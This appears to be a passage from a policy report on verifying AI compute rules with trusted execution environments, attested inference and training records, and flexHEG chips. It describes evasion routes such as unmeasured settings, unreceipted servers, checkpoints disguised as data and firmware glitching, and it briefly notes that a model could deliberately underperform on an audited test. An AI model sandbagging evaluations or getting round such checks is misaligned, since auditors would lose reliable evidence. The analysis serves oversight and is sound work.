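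Gloria Z's other reason is privacy. With attested software, a regulator could check a company's procedure for screening chats for misuse without reading the chats themselves. If the filter flags a chat, a second private system with its own published rules could decide what to do. For an age limit, an identity service could give the user a zero-knowledge proof of age, so that neither the company nor the auditor connects a name to a conversation.

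### Products, pilots and designs

A private inference service runs a model inside a TEE so that the service's operator can't read the prompts or answers. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on the network and on disk, but as Kerner explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026), the prompt is in plaintext while the model processes it.

| System | Status in December 2026 | Basis for an outside check |
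|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use | Outsiders can inspect the server software |
| Google Private AI Compute | In use | Users' devices check an attestation |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | In use | Attestation and published hashes of system images |
| Tinfoil | In use | Attestation that also covers a settings file |
| Cohere Model Vault | On sale | Cohere plans to publish the full serving software |
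| OpenAI Private Inference | Pilot with a few business customers | Attested environments |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design | Paper only | Source code open to all parties, and reproducible builds |

WhatsApp's system summarises messages and suggests replies without giving Meta, WhatsApp's owner, access to the text. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the system as combining AMD's and NVIDIA's confidential computing. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that any attempt to weaken the protection either shut the system down or become publicly discoverable.

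The leading AI developers have moved more slowly. Ansari reviewed the documentation of four large providers as of May 2026 and found that none offered attested inference through its API, although Google and Amazon sold the underlying TEEs (*Beyond Training*, 2026). Ansari attributed this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimated that providers could comply with a legal mandate within two to three years. OpenAI then announced its pilot on 25 November (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026).

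Privacy failures may increase demand for confidential computing. Many providers promise "zero data retention", but customers usually have no evidence that the software doesn't retain their data. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported signs of privacy failures at several providers, including some that involved requests covered by this promise. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that the marketplace OpenRouter responded by removing 125 services from its zero-retention list.

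Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) proposes a design, rather than describing a product, for cases where the model's owner, the user and the company that hosts the servers distrust one another. Its main idea is to keep the program separate from the confidential data. The program inside the TEE is a loader that can run many different models and contains nothing confidential, so all three parties can read its source code. The weights and prompts are sent to it later in encrypted form. An auditor could therefore inspect the software without seeing the model.

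### One answer, from source code to receipt

Suppose a company promises a regulator that its chatbot uses only model *M* and that every prompt and answer passes through safety filter *F*. The products and designs above cover most of the steps for checking this promise.

1. **Publish.** The company publishes the source code of its server program and filter, with build instructions and the hash of *M*'s weights. Anyone can build the program and calculate the measurement that a genuine server should report.
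2. **Measure.** A confidential virtual machine starts, and the CPU measures its contents. The program collects the GPU's report, which confirms a genuine GPU with known firmware. It also creates one key pair for receiving secrets and another for signing, and has the CPU include a hash of both public keys in the attestation.
3. **Check.** The customer's app sends a nonce, receives the attestation and compares the measurement with the published one.
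4. **Release the model key.** *M*'s weights are still encrypted. A key service run by the model's owner makes the same check and then sends the decryption key, locked so that only this virtual machine can open it. The program decrypts the weights, hashes them and stops if the hash isn't that of *M*.
5. **Serve.** The app encrypts the prompt for the virtual machine. The program runs the prompt through *F*, then through *M*, and runs the answer through *F* before returning it.
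6. **Sign a receipt.** The program signs a record containing the time, the hash of *M*, the version of *F*, the amount of computing used, and hashes of the prompt and answer with random values mixed in. It adds the receipt to a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the root.
7. **Audit.** The auditor repeats the check in step 3, picks receipts at random, verifies their signatures and confirms that the published tree includes them. It can also have a second confidential virtual machine run a request again and compare the answers.

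Because the attestation covers the signing key, the chip doesn't have to produce a new attestation for every answer, which can save a lot of time. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) measured a simpler method that hashes the model and produces a full attestation each time. For one prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Hashing took about 27 of the extra seconds. Over a chat of 50 prompts with a single attestation, the increase was 13%. In the talk *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu, one of the same researchers, puts the overhead at 0.17% to 1.17% with an attested signing key.

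Step 4 doesn't bind the model's owner, who could still run the weights on a server without the filter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a stricter arrangement for dangerous models, in which the model is trained inside a TEE and even the owner never has access to the plaintext weights. The owner could then run the model only in software that the key service accepts. The paper leaves the design of such a system to others.

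### Attesting a filter or a test score

Researchers have built parts of this procedure. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of developers who advertise a safety filter but don't run it. In the paper's system, a public wrapper program contains the filter and controls everything that enters or leaves an AI agent. The TEE measures the wrapper when the wrapper starts. The developer then loads the agent, which can stay private because the measurement doesn't cover it. With each answer, the user can receive an attestation that includes a hash of the prompt and response.

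Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. The wrapper ran in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's form of TEE. The system slowed the filters and responses by 25% to 38%. Producing an attestation took about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 0.005 seconds. The server cost $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, because an enclave must hold the entire system in memory. They also altered the filter's code, the attestation or the response in 210 trials, and verification caught every change.

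GPT-5.1 ran on an outside service, not in the enclave, so the attestation could show that the wrapper had sent a request to that service but not which model had answered. The test covers the filter but not the harder task of proving which model a company serves.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, worked on connecting a model to its safety test results. Their protocol has three stages:

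- In the optional preparation stage, a TEE converts the model into a smaller version with less precise weights and attests that one came from the other.
- In the audit stage, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and publishes an attestation that connects the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score.
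- In the use stage, another TEE loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that connects it to the prompt, the model and the score.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, reduced to 4 bits per weight, on four CPU cores in a Nitro Enclave. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts for each of three tests and compared the enclave with ordinary hardware.

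| Measure | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, one L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Compared with an ordinary CPU, the enclave reduced speed by only about 10% but doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger server. Most of the added cost came from using a CPU instead of a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves couldn't protect. Per token, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches the figure for the CPU without the enclave.) Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to have an overhead as low as a factor of five, but they did not build one.

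The GPU ran the model at 16 bits per weight, which probably explains much of its higher accuracy. This matters for the preparation stage because, if an auditor tests a compressed model and the company then serves the original, the attestation shows that the two are related but not that they behave alike. An attested score also can't reveal whether a model deliberately performed badly on the test.

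### A signed record of a training run

Training is harder to record than inference because a run lasts longer and uses far more data. The start-up EQTY Lab sells a system called Verifiable Compute, which it describes as a notary that records the data and code used in training and inference on Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs (EQTY Lab, 2024).

Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain the scheme in *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine first loaded. A temporary session key then signs any data or code loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can use these signatures to check that the software ran as the developer claims.

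The records link hashes and leave out the data. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a May 2025 talk for EQTY Lab, Morrison demonstrated this with MindEye 2, a brain-imaging model. EQTY Lab verified the model's benchmark results without repeating the work or showing the data to an outside auditor. Morrison put the overhead at 10% of the computing but did not explain how the company had measured it. Hedera (2024), a partner company, says the system anchors its records on Hedera's public ledger, which would make them hard to rewrite later.

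An auditor could use records of this kind to check, for example, a rule that limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer divides its run into three parts, and after each part the software saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at that moment) and signs a record. In this example, letters stand for hashes.

| Record | Code | Data | Starting weights | Final weights | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
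| 1 | *c* | *d*₁ | *w*₀ | *w*₁ | 2 × 10²³ |
| 2 | *c* | *d*₂ | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | 3 × 10²³ |
| 3 | *c* | *d*₃ | *w*₂ | *w*₃ | 3 × 10²³ |

The auditor verifies the signatures, checks that *w*₀ is an untrained model and that each later part starts from the weights the previous part ended with, and adds up the compute. The total of 8 × 10²³ FLOP is under the limit. If the developer secretly trained the model between the second and third parts, record 3 would start from weights other than *w*₂. If it continued training after record 3, the records would still look correct, but receipts from the inference service would contain the new weights' hash, which wouldn't match the hash of *w*₃. The developer could avoid this by using the new model only on servers that issue no receipts.

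Hashing a large dataset is difficult because it doesn't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them, usually in random order. If the program hashed the dataset once at the start, the machine's operator could change the data on the disk afterwards without changing the hash. If it hashed each record in a chain as it arrived, the final hash would depend on the order of the records.

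PAL\*M solves this with a multiset hash, which doesn't depend on order. The program joins each record *dᵢ* to its position *i* in the dataset, hashes the pair to a number, and multiplies all the numbers together:

*H*(*D*) = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*dₙ* ‖ *n*) mod *q*

With *q* = 97 and three records whose numbers are 5, 11 and 20, the result is 1,100 mod 97 = 33, whatever order the numbers are multiplied in. If the operator swaps the first two records on the disk, the program hashes different pairs, perhaps giving 7 and 30 in place of 5 and 11, and the result becomes 4,200 mod 97 = 29. PAL\*M uses a prime *q* of 2,048 bits, so nobody has a practical way to find other records that give the same result. A separate attestation can connect the multiset hash to the dataset's ordinary hash.

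Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on one H100 with an Intel TDX virtual machine. The table shows how much time PAL\*M added compared with the same protected machine without it.

| Task | Models | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset read from disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Phi-4 Mini | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.1% |
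| Evaluation on MMLU | The same three | 0.9–2.6% | 8–13% |
| Preparing a dataset | None | 0.4% | 60% |

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of the task. This overhead is small when a GPU spends 300 milliseconds on the record, but large when the program only splits text into tokens. However, a developer prepares a dataset once and can reuse the attestation.

The researchers also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to confirm that an operator who controls the host can't forge or replay PAL\*M's attestations. The proof assumes that the CPU and GPU work correctly and that nobody attacks them physically.

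These results make attested fine-tuning on one GPU look practical. They are much weaker evidence that attestation would be practical for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of GPUs. The GPT-2 training run took under seven hours, and that model dates from 2019. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its share of the data and that a verifier could multiply the hashes together, but they leave distributed training to future work, including what happens if some machines are corrupted.

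An auditor also can't tell from a correct record whether the training was allowed. If the developer won't hand over its code and data, software has to check them instead. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this. Developers could write their training code with a set of approved tools that block forbidden work, a program could scan the code and usage data, or the developer could make specific claims for a program to check. The software would then sign a certificate that reveals only that the job passed.

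### Settings outside the measurement

An attestation covers only what the chip measured. If a setting outside the measurement changes how the program behaves, the server can fail to behave as promised and still pass every check. The security company Trail of Bits found this problem in WhatsApp's system before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, eight of them high severity.

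*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a virtual machine that loaded files of environment variables after the measurement. These variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and on Linux some of them can make it load extra code. An operator could have added code to an approved server without changing its measurement. Trail of Bits also found that a hostile hypervisor could insert its own hardware-description tables, which can contain code that the operating system runs.

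The attestation check also didn't ensure that attestations were recent or came from Meta's own machines. As heise online's *Writing Help* explains, an attacker could therefore have broken into any AMD processor of the right type elsewhere and used it to impersonate the service. At first, the system also ran no security checks on its NVIDIA GPUs. According to heise online, NCC Group's (2025) separate review of the virtual machines' configuration found unnecessary network connections through which a compromised host could have extracted data.

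CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta dealt with every issue before release, while heise online says it fixed most of the critical ones. Supporters of commercial TEEs can reasonably count the episode in their favour, because a company paid for two outside reviews and fixed flaws that an inspector would otherwise have had to find. But Meta designed the system with attestation in mind and still missed these flaws, so a regulator should expect similar ones elsewhere.

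The remedy is to measure every setting that matters, or to have measured code reject any unexpected setting. Tinfoil, a private inference company, includes a commitment to its settings file in the launch measurement. According to Gloria Z, the first program to run enforces the file, collects the GPU's attestation and adds the results to the signed report.

Even a model's hash can omit details that affect what the model computes. If a program hashes the weights as one long list of numbers, the hash doesn't record how they were arranged. The numbers 1 to 6 give the same list whether they form two rows of three or three rows of two, but the model would do different arithmetic with each table. A developer could therefore build two different models with the same hash. Gloria Z warns that this risk arises when a developer leaves out details to hide a model's structure, or hashes the weights before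 a later step changes them.

Smaller system images leave less to measure and attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. Gloria Z suggests leaving out command shells, remote login and package managers, all of which could change the system after it is measured. The operating system kernel has to stay because the GPU's driver needs it.

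### Whether approved software obeys the rule

Even with a complete measurement, an auditor still has to match the program to its published source code and judge whether that code complies with the rule. The auditor can do the matching with a reproducible build, in which the developer fixes the exact version of every tool and library and removes anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. Any party can then build the program and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. Trail of Bits found that outsiders couldn't do this with WhatsApp's system images, which made independent review harder. Where exact reproduction isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, or relying on a version that a third party has built and checked, which requires trusting that party.

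Public logs address a different trick, in which a company shows auditors one version of its software but sends a particular user to a server running another. If users' apps accept only versions listed in a public log, the company has to list the second version where everyone can see it. In its post on Private Processing, Meta promised to publish the hashes of its system images on a third-party ledger. A log can't prevent a bad version from running, but according to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, it lets an auditor check later what ran on a given day.

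Reading the code is harder, because inference software is complex and its owner may want to keep parts of it secret. Gloria Z is unsure whether an auditor can judge such software without seeing all of it. Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't record or leak data, which would remove this obstacle for that one company. Kang proposes formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification. This suits rules that can be stated exactly, such as zero data retention.

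Many AI safety rules are less exact. An attestation can show that every prompt went through a particular filter, but the filter may not work. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe material, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting around it. The researchers warn developers not to advertise proof that a filter ran as proof that an agent is safe, and recommend that users accept only filters the research community considers best practice.

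A regulator could therefore use attestation to enforce a rule about procedure, such as "run version 3 of this filter on every request". To enforce a rule about results, such as "give no help with biological weapons", it would also need evidence that the procedure produces those results.

### What customers do not pay for

The market argument is strongest where customers and regulators want the same things, such as correct attestations, readable code and prompt repairs. But a customer worries about the host, while a regulator has to guard against the developer itself, and a treaty inspector may face a state. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little by defending its product against such powerful opponents, and also warns of neglected updates, ignored revocations and signature checks that don't verify anything, which commercial users might not notice.

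Customers also have little reason to pay for some of the records needed for governance, such as how much computing a company used on a given day. They want to know that nobody read their prompts. The demand for private inference doesn't extend to training, because a developer that trains its own model on its own machines has no customer to reassure. EQTY Lab does sell training records, but to companies that want to prove their own compliance.

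The market for private inference is also still small. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. Using a TEE also doesn't guarantee that a provider behaves well. In November 2026 a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter disconnected three providers as a result, apparently including Phala, which offers only TEE-based inference. Three providers are too few for a fair comparison, but the case shows why an auditor would need to examine the whole service, not only its attestations.

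Petrie and Aarne think that TEE-based records may be good enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. Between states, they see the records as a stopgap until more trusted hardware exists, partly because an owner with unrestricted access could attack the chips physically. They also point out that a TEE makes records harder to falsify but can't force a developer to keep them. EQTY Lab's system includes a "governance gate" that halts work when a required check fails, but it applies only to work that a developer chooses to run through it.

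## The case for chips designed to enforce and record rules

To stop developers from bypassing attestation, some researchers want to build the checks into the hardware, so that a chip won't work without them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such a system, called flexHEG. David Dalrymple came up with the idea and wrote the proposal with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the proposal.

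### Why rival states might want their own design

A government that fears falling behind won't restrain its AI developers unless it can confirm that its rivals are restraining theirs. Ordinary inspections could confirm this, but they would expose military and commercial secrets and might spread the technology the states are competing over. A neutral inspector who saw everything and reported only whether each state had complied would avoid both problems, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could agree on one. They propose using a device that would examine the work on the chip and release only a signed statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP.

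Commercial confidential computing does something similar, but Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect it to be inadequate for use between states. Its designers plan for attackers weaker than states, competition pushes them to cut security testing, and buyers can't easily judge how secure the product is. The security features also depend on the maker's other proprietary parts, so a government can't easily require other makers to copy them. NVIDIA's system fits much of this description, since its firmware is mostly closed and its protection against physical attacks is limited.

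The two researchers also modelled when such an agreement would hold. In their model, it is stable under three conditions: detection is fast enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning the race at 75% or less, both sides believe uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and neither values victory at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, cheating is worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01. A state that valued victory at 3 would get about 2 from cheating, so verification alone wouldn't hold it to the agreement.

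### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

In a flexHEG device, a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor, which is a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read the data and instructions that enter and leave, encrypt and sign what goes out, and stop the chip from working. Its design and software would be public. A GPU maker would probably refuse to publish the design of a whole GPU, but the guarantee processor is simpler and contains no trade secrets.

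*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical part of the series, recommends placing a component it calls an interlock on the chip's main data path. If that path is the only way into the chip, the operator can't send undeclared work around the interlock. The interlock's design also depends little on the chip's internals, so engineers could adapt it to different makes of chip.

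Checking a job would involve five steps:

1. The developer's software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers.
2. The guarantee processor logs the operation and the data it used.
3. It repeats a random part of the calculation and compares the results.
4. The interlock encrypts and authenticates data sent to other chips, so the log also shows where each result went.
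5. The guarantee processors compare the combined log with the agreed rule and sign a certificate that gives only the verdict.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU. If it rechecked 1 in 192 results at random, a developer who falsified 1,000 results would escape detection about 0.5% of the time, while one who falsified a single result would nearly always escape. The method therefore suits rules about large amounts of computing, where cheating requires falsifying many results.

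The enclosure has to prevent the owner from bypassing these mechanisms. If the verifier only wants to know about past use, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because an inspector can look for damage later. A promise about future use requires a tamper-responding enclosure, which disables the chip before the owner can defeat the rules. A fine conductive mesh in the walls could detect a break because its electrical properties would change, and a battery could keep the sensors running when the power is off. The response would erase the keys and could also destroy the chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, or tiny one-time switches called antifuses could permanently change its circuits. Capacitors would suit existing chips, but antifuses have to be part of the original design. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger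 it remotely.

AI chips are difficult to seal in a box because they produce a lot of heat and break down often. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which has to pass through the enclosure without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools. One option is a closed liquid loop inside the box that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. If technicians can't open an enclosure, it needs spare chips inside, or a single fault could put the whole unit out of use.

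### Counting FLOP without counting twice

Enforcing a limit on training compute requires counting operations across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip keeps only a running total and adds whatever total arrives with the data, A counts its own work twice. Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed.

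| Event | Single running total | Separate entries | Sum of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | 2,000 | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | 5,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 |

Every message between chips carries the sender's whole log. The receiver adds any chips missing from its own log and, for the others, keeps the higher of the two numbers. If *F*ᵢ is the entry for chip *i*, the update is:

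*F*ᵢ ← max(*F*ᵢ from the receiver's log, *F*ᵢ from the incoming log)

The total is the sum of all the entries and includes all work that could have influenced the data, whether or not it did. The operator must switch every chip off and on before a run, which clears any earlier results.

For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange, but a one-megabyte message would carry a log about 30 times its size. They suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of chips.

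A developer could try to get around the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as "training data". To prevent this, the interlock would hash all data from outside. An auditor would then confirm either where the data came from or that its hash had existed for a set time, such as three months. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, reaching 10²⁷ this way would take a developer about ten restarts and 30 months.

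The method still depends on an accurate count from each chip. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether this count would come from performance counters, program code or power use. The method also misses work whose results are never sent on, such as failed attempts at generating training examples.

### Proving that no large run took place

A count for one model can't show that the developer didn't train another. To check for other training runs, Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the guarantee processors issue signed receipts for everything the chips did, including any time they were idle. The developer then has to show that no receipt belongs to a forbidden run and that the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity.

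Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs that can each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could perform 2.59 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days.

| Use over 30 days | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Inference | 1.60 × 10²⁵ |
| Three separate training runs of 2 × 10²⁴ | 0.60 × 10²⁵ |
| Idle time, counted as unused capacity | 0.30 × 10²⁵ |
| Total on receipts | 2.50 × 10²⁵ |
| Unexplained | 0.09 × 10²⁵ |

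The three training runs combined are under the limit, and the unexplained remainder is too small to hide a forbidden run. But if the same remainder appeared every month, it would add up to more than 10²⁵ FLOP within 11 months, so the verifier would have to track it over time. The claim also covers only chips with guarantee processors.

Without reliable receipts, a developer could claim to use 80% of a data centre for inference while actually using all of it for one training run. The interlock's logs would expose this because they show which chips contributed to the same result. They would be less useful against a developer that trained several smaller models separately and combined them into one system elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting limits low enough to compensate for this workaround.

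The chip also can't detect why someone is using it. A search for software vulnerabilities looks the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them.

A device that can check a claim can usually enforce it too, by blocking any operation that would take a run over the limit. States could use the devices for enforcement or only for verification. They could also make binding commitments, in which an owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and can't remove it early.

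### Rules that several parties must approve

FlexHEG's rules are software, so the parties can change them without replacing the chips. A guarantee processor would install an update only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties had signed it, whereas a phone requires only its maker's signature. The processor would hash the update and count the valid signatures, ignoring duplicates and any from unknown signers.

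The choice of *k* determines who can block a change. If an update needs seven of ten votes, a state needs at least four votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, so their basic plan requires every member of a small group of states or blocs to sign. This makes it harder for some members to impose rules on another, but it also lets the member least worried about AI risks decide how strict the rules are.

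Owners might refuse to install stricter rules, so each version of the rules would expire after a period such as three months, and the chip would then lock. But if the states couldn't agree on the next version, every chip would lock. The plan therefore lets some of the states extend the current version.

If one state's signature is enough to extend the rules, a state could publicly approve stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority would prevent this, but in a group of three, two states could then threaten to shut down the third's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, which would make it impossible to approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

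An expired chip could also fall back to permanent basic rules instead of locking, such as a rule allowing any work on small clusters. This would limit the states' power over owners, but nobody could force owners to install a correction if the basic rules had a flaw. Even a perfect voting system wouldn't bind a state that makes its own chips, because that state could start making them without guarantee processors.

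### Counters and expiring licences

Cheaper proposals would limit how much a chip computes without examining the work. The H100 already has performance counters for FLOP, memory access and network traffic. According to a RAND analysis cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a chip maker could add circuits that stop the chip when a counter reaches a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible to firmware. NVIDIA also turns them off in full confidential mode, so a chip would need protected counters to enforce a limit in that mode.

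Offline licensing requires an owner to keep renewing permission to use a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that perform operations only with a valid cryptographic licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) treats the licence as a budget of FLOP. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply until an authority grants another. A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use up a budget of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days.

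The licence has to expire because an owner could block a "stop" signal. The licence can arrive on a storage device, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. If the licence limits operations instead of time, the owner can leave chips idle and save their unused operations for one large run. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk.

Licensing could also make developers keep records. An authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence until auditors had received evidence about the chip's recent work. A developer that stopped providing records would lose the use of its chips when their licences ran out.

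Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that some existing chips could support offline licensing within a year through a firmware change. The chip would need to verify its firmware, block old versions from being reinstalled and have secure permanent memory. Public documents suggest that the H100 meets all three requirements. But an attacker might load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, which can make the check pass by mistake. Such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

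### Thousands of small security blocks

A firmware lock has a few critical points that an attacker can target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead spread thousands of independent locks across the chip. Each lock, or security block, controls a small but essential function, such as part of an addition circuit or a switch that directs data. It works as follows:

1. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero each time the chip powers on.
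2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the owner sends to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the licence with a public key built permanently into its circuits, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its function and the chip's results become faulty.

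The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If the authority issued two licences a day for each of 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, it would issue about 3.7 × 10¹³ licences over five years. A random 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

Most of the block consists of circuits that check the signature. A compact design needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate this comes to 36,000. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

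10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors

(4 × 10⁸) ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 0.005 = 0.5%

This is a share of the transistor count, so it gives only a rough idea of the area the blocks would take up. Ansari argues that 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against leaks through power use or timing. But even if each block needed three times as many, the blocks would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors. It may be harder to fit thousands of blocks into a chip's layout without slowing the chip down or introducing faults that prevent legitimate use.

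To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. The blocks store only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal. However, a flaw in their shared design or theft of the authority's private key could defeat them all at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several types of block, including some that don't use cryptography, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the signing keys.

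Operators of isolated data centres may object to sending out the nonces, since 10,000 of them come to 160 kilobytes of random-looking data in which someone could hide secrets. The basic design also controls only whether a chip works and doesn't record what the chip computed, so it can't prove that a training run was small. Petrie suggests that later versions could allow only approved models or keep a log spread across the blocks.

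### Feasibility and timelines

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The third level, "requires R&D", means an idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Attestation built on commercial TEEs | Near-term |
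| Attestation that could resist a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| On-chip FLOP metering | Requires R&D |
| Claims verified by flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least developed. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of published work, and some of the information was already out of date. For example, Ansari also rates using TEEs to check AI workloads as "requires R&D", partly on the grounds that GPU confidential computing didn't support several GPUs at once. NVIDIA had offered multi-GPU support since April 2025.

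There is less evidence for purpose-built hardware. According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured flexHEG or the security blocks, or tested them against physical attacks. Simpler prototypes exist. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reports work on a demonstration unit made from ordinary parts for under $5,000, most of which paid for the AI processor. They didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne later mentioned a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. Neither prototype shows that a sealed device could monitor a frontier training run or withstand attacks by a state.

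Ansari cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. The new chips would then take about four years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari fears this may be too late, because governments can impose such designs only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade between about 2032 and 2036.

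Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones in frontier development. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before the biggest data centres were finished. By their estimate, a design built into new chips in 2025 would have missed that date, so meeting the goal depended on faster methods.

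### Retrofits and a staged start

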